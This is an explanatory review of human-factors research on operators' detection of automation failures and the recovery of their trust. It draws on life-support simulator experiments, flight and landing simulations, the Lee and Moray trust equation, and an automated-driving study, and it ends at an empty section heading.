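# How Detection and Trust Recover After an Operator Notices the First Automation Failure

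## What changes when an operator notices the first failure?

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person, the operator, watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Pilots supervise an autopilot this way, and control-room staff supervise a plant. The operator often also has an automated aid that gives a diagnosis, warning or recommendation, which the operator may accept or reject. Such automation usually works, and people often miss its first failure. Once they notice a failure, they tend to trust the automation less, and they may treat it differently for some time.

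In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey put engineering students in charge of a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which valves sometimes blocked and sensors broke. An aid diagnosed each fault. For some students, the first 20 diagnoses were correct and the next one was wrong. A student who checked the right gauges could see that the readings did not fit and reject the diagnosis. The aid itself had not changed, and its record was still good, at 20 correct diagnoses out of 21, or about 95 percent. But the student, who had known only from the experimenters' warning that the aid could be wrong, had now seen it happen.

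Many operators don't notice the first failure, meaning the first time the automation errs in their own experience. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave students an aid that raised the alarm correctly at nineteen faults and stayed silent at the next. Of the students who had never seen the aid fail, 80 percent missed that fault. When an aid gives a wrong diagnosis, operators may follow it, which is called a commission error. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the share of people who made this error varied from 21 to 75 percent across earlier simulator studies.

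The usual explanation for why people respond so poorly to a first failure is that nobody expects it, and NASA teaching slides give this reason. Wickens and colleagues, in *Identifying Black Swans* (2009), divide the reaction to a surprising event into noticing, diagnosing and responding. Low expectancy can delay all three, but the more serious problem is that the operator may not notice the event at all. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute over-reliance on automation to the long period when it works properly before a first failure.

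Operators can start missing more automation failures after a short time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while automation watched for system malfunctions. The automation's reliability, the share of cases it got right, stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the automation's failures than the others. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable, so competition from other tasks seems to be part of the cause.

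Researchers call this lapse complacency, which means checking the automation less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which presents a questionnaire on the subject, lists three conditions that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some normative rate, and performs worse as a result. An operator who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may be dividing attention sensibly, and will still sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency until someone has determined how much checking was appropriate.

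### Four things that can recover

"Recovery" after a failure can refer to detection, checking, trust or reliance. They are related, but they need not move together.

Detection is recognising that the automation has failed. Experimenters measure it by the share of failures people catch or the time they take to catch them. With either measure, they must decide when a late response counts as a miss. Bahner and colleagues recorded a missed alarm if a student had not acknowledged the fault by the time a cabin reading passed the outer limit of its target range.

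Checking means looking at independent information to verify what the automation indicates or does. In the life-support simulator, each gauge stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and then shows for ten seconds, so the computer logs every look. Bahner and colleagues took two measures from this log. The first was the number of clicks per minute in the two minutes before a fault, when the aid indicated that all was well. The second was the share of the relevant gauges that a student opened before accepting a diagnosis.

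People can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, so more checking does not necessarily improve detection. In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 18 people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, even though 11 of them had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong. People who caught the error had spent much longer than usual on the readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who followed it had spent no longer than usual. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of clicks can therefore overstate how much people verified.

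Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve his or her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For automation, this means expecting the system to do its job when the operator cannot be sure that it will. The standard measure is a rating. Manzey and colleagues asked students "How much did you trust in the assistance system AFIRA?" and had them answer on a ten-point scale. They included the question in an 18-item questionnaire so that the students would not guess what the study was about.

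Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the advice, leaving the automation switched on, or not checking it. Lee and See adopt a scheme in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. So an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload is too high to manage without it.

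*Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), a review from the American research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Riley in which people kept relying on automation after it failed. Students could hand a simple sorting task to automation that was right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. Between 35 and 50 percent of them used it, depending on workload, and that share did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Judged by reliance alone, the failure would seem to have made little difference to these people, but their trust may have changed.

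The opposite mismatch also occurs. In the life-support simulator, trust crept back after an early failure while checking stayed high.

### Recovery to what level?

A claim that something has recovered needs a baseline, and the literature offers three.

One standard for comparison is performance without automation. Manzey and colleagues had a comparison group that diagnosed every fault by hand, and *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), a study of people searching for mines, included blocks of unaided trials. This standard is demanding. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) found that people doing several tasks at once were worse at spotting a single failure of automated engine control than at spotting engine malfunctions under manual control.

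Another baseline is performance with the automation before complacency set in, which would be roughly the first 20 minutes of the 1993 flight simulation. Molloy and Parasuraman found the same decline with a single failure. More people caught it when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Only the group with no task besides watching the engine display did equally well early and late.

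The remaining candidate for a baseline is the level just before the failure. This is the natural baseline for trust, and trust recovery usually means that trust rises back towards that level after a failure. It is close to useless for detection, because detection is likely to be at its worst just before the first failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator catches 90 percent of faults when working unaided. With automation, the operator catches 80 percent of its failures in the first few minutes but only 40 percent after an hour. The operator then notices a failure and catches 70 percent over the next hour. This is a large improvement on the 40 percent just before the noticed failure, but it is still below the 80 percent from before complacency set in and 20 percentage points below unaided detection. A report that detection "recovered" therefore means little unless it names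 the baseline.

The recovery of detection and the recovery of trust can also conflict. An operator whose detection recovers has become more vigilant, but as trust returns, the operator moves back towards the state of mind in which first failures are missed, and may become less vigilant again. Whether trust should recover depends on calibration, Lee and See's term for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time and the operator had come to treat it as infallible, trust should not return fully to its old level. If the operator reacts to one mistake by ignoring the aid, some trust should recover. Researchers cannot tell from trust ratings alone which of the two has happened, because a seven on a ten-point scale does not correspond to a particular failure rate.

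### What kind of failure, and who noticed it?

Operators learn nothing from a failure they don't notice. Their trust may even keep growing through occasional faults because, as Lee and See point out, people monitor highly trusted automation less. This section is about failures that the operator recognises at the time or soon afterwards. Many operators recognise them only afterwards. In the life-support simulator, the alarm light stays red after a wrong repair order, so a student who followed a bad diagnosis can still notice the failure about a minute later, when the repair has had no effect, though by then the student has lost time on the wrong repair.

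Experimenters cannot assume that operators notice failures, even in training. Bahner and colleagues wanted one of their student groups to experience two missed alarms before the main session. They had the students write down every fault they saw and told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit. Without such a step, a finding that experiencing failure made no difference could mean only that the students had not noticed the failures.

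Faults also differ in how long they last. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the automation returns to its earlier capability (a broken part that somebody repairs), from chronic ones, which permanently lower its capability (a software bug). After an acute failure, trust declines and then recovers. After a chronic failure, it keeps declining until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Trust then rises because operators have become better at using the automation, not because the automation has improved. How much trust should fall depends on the kind of failure, but an operator who has just seen a first failure usually cannot tell which kind it was.

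The type of error also matters, because different errors expose the operator to different risks. A warning system can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and an aid that also offers a diagnosis can give wrong advice. A false alarm prompts the operator to check the thing that will show it is false. A missed alarm produces no signal, so only an operator who was already watching the raw readings will catch it. The researcher Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which he used in the narrower sense of taking no precautions while it is silent.

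A single reliability figure doesn't show how many errors are false alarms and how many are misses. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, the automation was right in 83 of every 100 trials under both settings. One setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses per 100 trials, and the other produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses.

What people learn from a failure can be just as specific. The students whom Bahner and colleagues had exposed to missed alarms checked the gauges more often during quiet periods, 19 times a minute compared with 14 for students who had only heard that failures were possible. They did not check the aid's diagnoses any more closely. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant gauges, and when the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of all the students followed it. The analysis included only 23 people, so the exact percentages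 deserve little weight. However, an earlier experiment from the same research group found that practice with wrong diagnoses improved the checking of diagnoses but did not change checking during quiet periods.

How far distrust spreads beyond the failed part is less certain. Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray as evidence that distrust spreads between functions of a system, while Lee and See cite the same experiment as evidence that it does not spread to similar but independent controllers. Both readings could be right if distrust spreads within a piece of equipment but not beyond it.

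### An experiment that would measure recovery

To measure recovery directly, an experimenter would take operators through several failures and vary the number of correct cases between failures from group to group. A second failure after five correct cases shows how alert operators are at that point, but testing whether the alertness lasts requires other groups whose second failure comes after twenty or a hundred. Between failures, the computer would log operators' checking on every case, and operators would rate their trust every few cases. After each failure, the experimenter would confirm that the operator had noticed it. Two comparison groups, one working without automation and one with automation that never failed, would provide baselines and help separate the effect of the failure from practice and fatigue.

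Such an experiment is hard to run because realistic failures are rare. Slides from a 2021 National Academies presentation use the example of a 0.1 percent failure rate, at which a typical user never encounters a failure. The longer sessions in the life-support simulator included twenty correctly diagnosed faults in two hours. At that pace, a 0.1 percent failure rate would mean about 100 hours of work per failure for each participant. Experimenters can make failures more frequent, but then the automation is no longer the highly reliable kind that people stop checking. If they instead keep to one or two failures per person, each person contributes only one or two yes-or-no results on detection, so the study needs a great many people. Frequent trust ratings add another problem, since they may prompt an operator to check the aid.

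Few studies come close to this design. Lee and See observed that most theories and analytic techniques in the field did not account for the passage of time. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues has several of the design's features: groups with and without an early failure, runs of five or twenty correct diagnoses, and a log of every gauge the students opened. But each student encountered only one or two failures and rated trust only before each half-hour block and at the end, so about five faults occurred between ratings.

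## Is the second failure caught more often than the first?

In the second life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if the aid had already given them a wrong one. At the end of the session, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail. The numbers are small, and the conditions favoured learning, because an alarm told the students when to look and the earlier failure was over well before the next one came. Detection was slow or poor even after earlier failures in studies where failures followed each other closely or where people monitored automation while busy with other work.

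### A wrong diagnosis at the start and another at the end

On the first of three days, the 88 students practised for about four hours, learning to find and repair seven kinds of fault by hand. On the second day they had to pass a 45-minute test. On the third day they first used the aid, which diagnosed faults and carried out the repair if they confirmed the diagnosis. Its diagnoses were all correct during a short practice run, but the experimenters warned the students that it would not always be right and told them to check every diagnosis before confirming it. The students also had two other tasks, noting the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

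The experimenters randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. Two groups worked for one half-hour block, in which the aid diagnosed five faults correctly and then got one wrong. The other two worked for four blocks, with twenty correct diagnoses before the wrong one. Within each pair, one group also received a wrong diagnosis for the first fault of the session, so the failure at the end was its second. All the students expected five blocks, so they could not guess when the session would end.

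The table gives the number of students in each group who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

This design compares different people at the same point in a session. In a comparison of each person's first and second failures, people might do better the second time only because of practice. Here, the students with and without an earlier failure had handled almost the same number of faults before the last one.

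Eighty percent of the students caught a first failure, and 95 percent caught a second. In the earlier of the two experiments, 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid (93 percent) correctly diagnosed the fault that the aid got wrong. So after one failure, students with an aid seem to have done about as well as students without one. This comparison is loose because it spans two experiments and the group without an aid had only 14 students.

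The students who had seen a failure also checked more. Manzey and colleagues measured this in the two groups that worked for four blocks, counting only the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. Students who had not seen a failure opened 92.0 percent of the gauges they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 97.4 percent for students who had seen one. The difference was already there in the first block. Both groups took about equally long between the alarm and their decision.

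A gap of five percentage points in checking looks too small to explain such a large drop in errors. How people read the gauges may be part of the explanation. The simulation stopped as soon as students accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and they then had to report which gauges they had looked at and what the gauges had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened every gauge they needed. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it anyway.

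Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 could recall all the necessary readings. So an earlier failure may make people open a few more gauges and also take in the readings. This is a guess, because the researchers did not break down recall by whether the student had seen a failure before.

Catching more failures is an improvement only if people still accept good advice. The experiment did not measure how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so they may have caught more failures partly because they had become more suspicious of every diagnosis. General suspicion is unlikely to explain most of the increase, though, because in the recall results nearly all the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could cite the readings that contradicted it.

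### What happened to trust in the meantime

The trust ratings came from the same two four-block groups. In the group that met no failure until the end, trust was fairly high after training and rose over the first three blocks. When the aid failed, trust fell sharply, to slightly below its starting level. In the group with an early failure, trust had dropped steeply by the end of the first block, even though the aid had been right five times since the failure. It rose slowly over the next two blocks but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than a first failure had.

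Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the trust lost in one early failure. The timing of the ratings makes this a rough figure. The first rating after the early failure came after five correct diagnoses. Trust may have started to recover by then, and nobody measured its lowest point. The last rating before the second failure came after fifteen, so the estimate extends slightly beyond the data.

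The figure also depends on the baseline. The researchers use "compensate" to mean that trust returned to roughly its level after training. Over the same period, trust in the aid rose above its starting level among students who had seen no failure. Students with an early failure still trusted the aid less than that group at the last rating before the final failure, about an hour and a half into the session.

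### How firm is the result?

Reichenbach and colleagues describe the same 88 students in their conference report, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The researchers compared the totals of 9 and 2 with a chi-square test, which put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 3 percent. That test is approximate and can understate the probability when counts are this small. Fisher's exact test, which calculates it directly from the counts, gives about 0.049 (two-sided), just under the conventional limit of 0.05. If one more of the students with an earlier failure had followed the wrong diagnosis, the result would have been about 0.12.

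Almost all of the improvement came from the groups whose final failure followed five correct diagnoses. In those groups, six students made an error when there had been no earlier failure, and none did when there had been one. After twenty correct diagnoses, the numbers were three and two.

The benefit of noticing a failure may wear off, but the error counts are too small to show it. There were 0 errors among 22 students after the short gap and 2 among 22 after the long one, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. With 22 people, a count of 0 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 15 percent, and a count of 2 with anything from about 1 to 29 percent. An experimenter would need roughly 140 people in each group to distinguish reliably between error rates of 5 and 15 percent. The trust ratings are consistent with the benefit wearing off, since trust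 was still well down after five correct diagnoses and had largely recovered by the last block of the longer session.

The groups with no earlier failure also contributed to the pattern, because their errors fell from 6 after five correct diagnoses to 3 after twenty. If a long run of correct advice makes people careless, errors should have risen. The drop is small enough to be chance, but then the contrast between the short and long sessions may be chance too.

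Error rates on a first failure also vary considerably between experiments, even when the task is nearly the same. In the earlier experiment, an aid of the same type gave its first wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 5 of 14 students (36 percent) followed it. In the later experiment, the first wrong diagnosis came after 20 correct ones, and 3 of 22 students (14 percent) followed it. This difference is larger than the difference that an earlier failure made, so the size of that effect is much less certain than its direction.

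The timing of the early failure also limits what the experiment can show. The aid failed on the first fault of the session, soon after the experimenters had warned the students to check everything and before the aid had built up any record beyond a short practice run. These students had had no time to grow complacent, so the experiment tested whether an early failure keeps people careful. In practice, the more common question is whether a failure makes people careful again after a long run of good performance has made them careless. Testing that would require a group that received, for example, twenty correct diagnoses, a wrong one, five more correct ones and then another wrong one.

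There are still reasons to believe the result. The researchers predicted its direction, the checking data agree with it, and an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which students encountered failures during training, points the same way. It is reasonable to expect that people who have noticed one wrong diagnosis will be better at catching another soon afterwards, but the improvement could be anywhere from slight to nearly complete.

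### When the next failure comes too soon

Failures often come in clusters because one broken component can disable others. An operator who is still dealing with one failure when the next arrives may stay with the first and respond late to the second. Researchers call this cognitive lock-up.

In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (Jipp, 2016), 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions and reacted more slowly to a consecutive failure than to an initial one. People with better working memory and a better ability to sustain attention reacted faster, and these abilities made more difference for the later failure. According to *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2016), the participants were students watching displays similar to those in an Airbus A320, and the autopilot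 failed before one of the engines did.

This result is compatible with the life-support experiment. Jipp's participants had to shift their attention from one problem to another, whereas the life-support students had repaired the earlier fault and then seen at least five correct diagnoses. A person may have become more suspicious of the automation and still respond late to a second failure because their attention is on the first.

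*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances on a simulated ship, some of them real and some false alarms. The false alarms made the students look at the automated systems more often, but also made them take longer to solve problems, partly because they worked through the problems one at a time.

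Gawron links this tunnel vision to the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami, in which the crew became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear indicator and stopped monitoring their altitude. According to *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, a review of the subject, the accident may be a better example of distraction than of cognitive lock-up, though it is often cited as a case of lock-up. Lock-up would mean the crew were slow to switch to a problem they knew about, but they never detected the loss of altitude. An operator dealing with one failure may be slow to switch to the next or miss it altogether.

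### When failures keep coming

The 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh is harder to reconcile with the life-support result. Its automation failed repeatedly, so participants had many opportunities to learn that it could fail, but those whose automation had constant reliability kept missing many of its failures.

Gawron reports figures from a summary of related work by Parasuraman and colleagues (1996). Participants detected 70 percent of malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves alongside their other tasks, but fewer than 40 percent when they only supervised automation that did the monitoring. Among pilots, the figure was below 60 percent.

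Several differences between the tasks could explain why earlier failures helped in one case and not in the other. A red alarm alerted the life-support students to every fault, and they then had to decide whether the aid's diagnosis was right, so they did not have to keep watch for its errors. People in the flight simulation had to look at the engine display at the right moment while steering and managing fuel. Knowing that the automation can fail is enough to make someone check a diagnosis already on the screen, but it is less effective at making someone repeatedly turn from another task to check a display that is usually fine.

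The consequences of an error may also matter. In the life-support study, a student who followed a wrong diagnosis had to control the affected system by hand until a correct repair was complete. That much extra work makes a failure hard to ignore, while a missed failure with no obvious consequence gives the operator little reason to change anything.

It is also possible that people in the flight simulation had learned how often the automation failed and settled on an amount of monitoring that left time for their other tasks. The 1993 finding that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task supports this explanation. If so, they missed failures partly because they chose to prioritize other tasks, and one more failure of a familiar kind would not have changed that choice. Operators can change their view of an aid that has always been right after its first failure,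 but they learn almost nothing new from its tenth.

Failures occurred in both groups, so their occurrence alone cannot explain why people did better when reliability varied. Changes in the failure rate seem to have kept people watching, perhaps because they could not settle into a fixed routine.

People adjust how closely they watch automation to how often it fails. Gawron reports that in another experiment in the 1996 summary, people caught a larger share of the automation's failures when it was less reliable. But an overall detection rate does not show how detection changed from one failure to the next. Two people could each catch half of twenty failures even if one steadily improved and the other steadily got worse.

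The same limitation affects other studies with many failures. Target cueing, in which a marker shows where a target is likely to be, would suit the question well because each search is short and an experimenter can make the cue wrong many times in one session. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) reports two cueing experiments, but their stated aim was to weigh the clutter that information adds to a helmet-mounted display against the disadvantage of looking down at a handheld one. That is a separate question from how people treat a cue after it has misled them.

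Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared four kinds of aid in a simulated command-and-control task. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, people given wrong advice made less accurate decisions than people with no aid, especially when the aid recommended a single option as the best. This comparison measures how harmful wrong advice is. Testing whether people recover from it would require each person's accuracy on the first wrong recommendation, the second, and so on.

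Even if operators catch the second failure more often than the first, the improvement could have more than one cause. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of automated driving that fails without warning, cautions that people who meet the same few failures repeatedly may become highly practised at responding to them. A driver who corrects the fifth sudden drift faster than the first may have learned the steering movement without becoming more watchful. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by making a later failure unlike the earlier ones.

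### Does a missed failure teach anything?

An unnoticed failure looks to the operator like another success. Few experiments isolate this case because many tasks eventually reveal the error.

The alarm in the life-support simulator stays red after a wrong repair, so most students in the early-failure groups probably knew that the aid had been wrong, even if they did not catch the error in time. Manzey and colleagues do not report how many followed that first wrong diagnosis, so it is unclear whether someone who catches an error learns as much as someone who acts on it and deals with the result.

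*Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, a NASA experiment by Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, compared people who had noticed an earlier event with people who had missed it. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. Sixty non-pilots flew the last five minutes of a simulated landing twice. Automation did all the flying for a third of them, another third steered while automation controlled the speed, and the rest controlled both. About ten seconds before touchdown in the first landing, a truck drove onto the runway. In the second landing, a small plane flew across just above the runway.

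Seventy percent of the participants (42 of 60) missed the truck, and half (30 of 60) missed the plane. Most of the improvement occurred under full automation, where misses fell from 17 of 20 to 9. They fell from 10 to 7 with partial automation and from 15 to 14 with none.

Of the 18 people who had seen the truck, 15 (83 percent) also saw the plane, compared with 15 of the 42 (36 percent) who had missed the truck. This difference could mean that people have to notice an event to learn from it. But people who are good at spotting things would be more likely to see both the truck and the plane even if nobody learned anything in between, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

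The experiment also doesn't show what happens after a miss that nobody mentions. After the first landing, every participant filled in a questionnaire about whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. Even those who had seen nothing could infer that they had missed something, so their later improvement may be a response to the question. It may also reflect the change from a truck to a plane, if the plane was easier to spot. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how well people watch for hazards while automation flies, which is related to, but not the same as, how well they catch the automation's own errors.

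All three groups got the same questionnaire, so the difference between them is still informative. Under full automation, 8 of the 17 people who had missed the truck later saw the plane, compared with 2 of 15 among those flying entirely by hand. The full-automation group also rated the second landing as more mentally demanding than the first and reported putting in more effort, while the other two groups' overall workload ratings fell. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that people with little to do used their spare attention to look around, while people who were busy flying had none to redirect.

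That would help explain the 1993 flight simulation, where people had other tasks and their detection stayed poor. It also suggests that telling operators about a failure they missed can substitute for noticing it, if they have time to act on what they learn.

### How soon does detection improve?

Experimenters can measure detection only when the automation fails. In the life-support experiment, detection was next measured five correct diagnoses after the first failure, about half an hour into the session, and by then none of the 22 students followed the wrong advice. The improvement may have happened all at once after the first failure or gradually over that half hour. An early change seems more likely, because the students who had seen a failure were already opening more gauges during the first block.

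Trust was still low at that point, so good detection did not require trust to recover first, and the low trust may even have helped. After twenty correct diagnoses, when trust had mostly returned, 2 of 22 students followed the wrong advice, which is too few errors to show whether detection had worsened.

Much less is known about how quickly people respond to a second failure. The life-support students who had seen a failure took no longer than the others to decide about correct diagnoses, but Manzey and colleagues did not report separate times for catching a wrong one. Jipp found slower reactions to later failures, but only when they closely followed the first. In the NASA landings, participants reported afterwards what they had seen, so there were no reaction times.

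Any comparison of speed also has to use failures of the same kind. Gawron describes a simulator study by Beringer and Harris in which 24 pilots took between 1.09 and 4.88 seconds to respond to a sudden roll, but some took more than 70 seconds to respond to a slow change in pitch. A difference that large could easily hide any effect of an earlier failure. In Jipp's experiment the autopilot failed first and an engine second, so part of the delay may have come from the type of failure rather than its order.

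The longest gap between two failures in the life-support experiment was about two hours. Manzey and colleagues note that in real workplaces the effects of experience with automation usually develop over months and years. With a highly reliable system, an operator may also go months before a second failure, and a one-afternoon experiment cannot show whether the first failure still affects the operator by then.

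## How far does trust fall, and how long does it take to rebuild?

Trust is easier to track after a failure than detection is, because operators can rate their trust at any time. In most of the studies below, trust fell immediately and returned to its earlier level before the session ended. Where the size of the fall is known, it ranged from barely measurable to about a third of the previous rating. Recovery took from one good trial to about twenty correct diagnoses in the life-support experiment.

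### The pasteurisation plant

Much of the later work builds on an experiment John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Faults began on trials 26 and 40, when a pump stopped responding accurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and dropped steeply after each fault.

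Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. The fault on trial 26 seems to have been transient, and the one that began on trial 40 continuous.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it reads:

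T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

T(t) is trust after the current trial, and T(t−1) is trust after the previous one. P is performance, as a percentage of the best the plant and its operator could achieve. F is the size of the fault, coded from 0 (no fault) to 4. A code of 1 means the pump was 15 percent off its setting, and 4 means it was 35 percent off. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form that also includes a random term for everything else that affects a rating.

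The first term produces the lag because each trust rating carries over 57 percent of the previous one, so anything that lowered trust on the last trial still lowers it on this one. The two terms for the current trial add the immediate effects of performance and fault size. Trust changes by 0.062 points for each percentage point of performance, so a 20-point drop in performance immediately lowers trust by about 1.2 points. Each step in fault size lowers trust by 0.74 points, so the largest fault lowers it by about 3 points.

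The terms for the previous trial's performance and fault have the opposite signs to the current trial's terms, so they cancel part of the carry-over. They reduce the share of a one-trial fault's effect that remains on the next trial from 57 percent to 17 percent. After a one-trial drop in performance, 36 percent of the effect remains on the next trial. In both cases, each later trial keeps 57 percent of what remained on the trial before.

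The table gives a worked example for a plant that normally runs at 80 percent of its best performance. During a fault of the largest size, performance drops to 60 percent.

| Trial | Trust, if the fault lasts one trial | Trust, if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault begins | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 trial later | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 trials later | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 3 trials later | 8.8 | 3.1 |
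| 4 trials later | 8.9 | 2.9 |

After a passing fault, trust regains about three-quarters of its loss on the next trial and then approaches its old level more slowly. Under a continuing fault, trust keeps falling after the first drop, towards 2.7. If the operators learn to work around the fault and bring performance back to 80 percent, the equation predicts that trust will rise again, but only to about 5 while the fault remains. This fits Lee and See's account of chronic faults, in which trust recovers because people get better at managing the automation.

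The equation is a compact description of one experiment, but it is weak evidence that trust recovers fully, because its form forces trust to return to its earlier level once the fault is over and performance has recovered. It also uses the same coefficients throughout, so it cannot show whether a second fault lowers trust less than the first. It has no upper limit, so at perfect performance trust settles at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation does not explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms, and that applying it elsewhere requires first defining what counts as performance and as a fault.

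Lee and Moray's model did not fit the data better when they included trials before the previous one. Raeth and Reising still gave their model a longer memory, because they wanted to represent combat pilots with different levels of experience. They replaced the previous trial's values with a weighted average over a longer period and simulated a three-hour mission with seven faults. Trust fell to 19 percent of the maximum for a simulated pilot whose memory faded gradually, and to 14 percent for one who gave recent events far more weight. But the pilot with the longer memory took about 17 minutes longer to get back to 90 percent. No real pilots rated their trust, so these figures only show what the model's assumptions imply. If those assumptions hold, a longer memory reduces the loss of trust but slows its recovery, so someone who reacts mildly to a failure will not necessarily get over it sooner.

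In the plant, trust ratings also correlated with behaviour. In a later experiment, Lee built a model that combined trust with operators' confidence in their own manual control and each operator's standing bias. It accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers.

### Two swerves on a motorway

Ratings taken once per trial cannot show how trust changes within a trial. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, asked for trust ratings within seconds of a failure. They put 40 drivers with little or no experience of automated driving in a simulated car that kept its lane and speed by itself on a motorway. The drivers could watch YouTube videos while the car drove, but remained responsible for safety and could take over whenever they thought it necessary. The experimenters told them nothing about the system's limits.

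Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes, and the failures came in the third. The car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened roughly two and four minutes into the drive for 20 drivers, and roughly ten and twelve minutes in for the other 20. The experimenters asked over an intercom eight times per drive, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?", and drivers answered from 1 to 7. They gave ratings 10 and 90 seconds after each event.

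Ebinger and colleagues tracked trust in the early-failure group, which had about ten minutes of good driving left after the second swerve. Trust fell significantly after the first swerve, by an average of 31 percent from the rating just before it. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, trust was already rising, and it kept rising over the next two ratings. It had recovered fully by the end of the drive.

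Eye-tracking glasses recorded how the drivers divided their looking time between the driving and the video. Drivers checked the driving more after the failure, but checking fell back about as quickly as it had risen, and by the end of the drive it did not differ detectably from its level at the start. Ebinger and colleagues had expected it to fall slowly, as trust was slowly rebuilt. Trust went on changing for longer than checking did. However, the researchers measured checking in one-minute periods that did not line up with each swerve, and they say they cannot tell from these data whether trust and checking recover at different speeds.

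The experiment provides limited evidence about a first failure. It had two failures a couple of minutes apart, so it can't show how trust would have developed after the first alone. The drivers had also just finished a drive designed to feel risky, with heavy rain, poor visibility, half of their pay apparently at stake, and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. The experimenters told them that each drive used a different version of the automation, but drivers who had already felt the car drift four times may have found the larger swerves less surprising.

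Average trust was 3.8 during the risky drive, about a third lower than the 5.7 during the calm first drive. This difference accompanied bad conditions and slight swerves, and it was about as large as the immediate effect of a strong swerve.

Here, too, whether trust "recovered fully" depends on the baseline. The early-failure group had been driving for only about two minutes when the car first swerved, so their trust had had little time to build. No group had a third drive without failures, so it is unclear whether these drivers ended up trusting the car as much as they would have if it had never swerved. With 20 people, a comparison of the first and last ratings could also easily miss a small lasting loss of trust.

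### A car that pulls over, and drivers who know why

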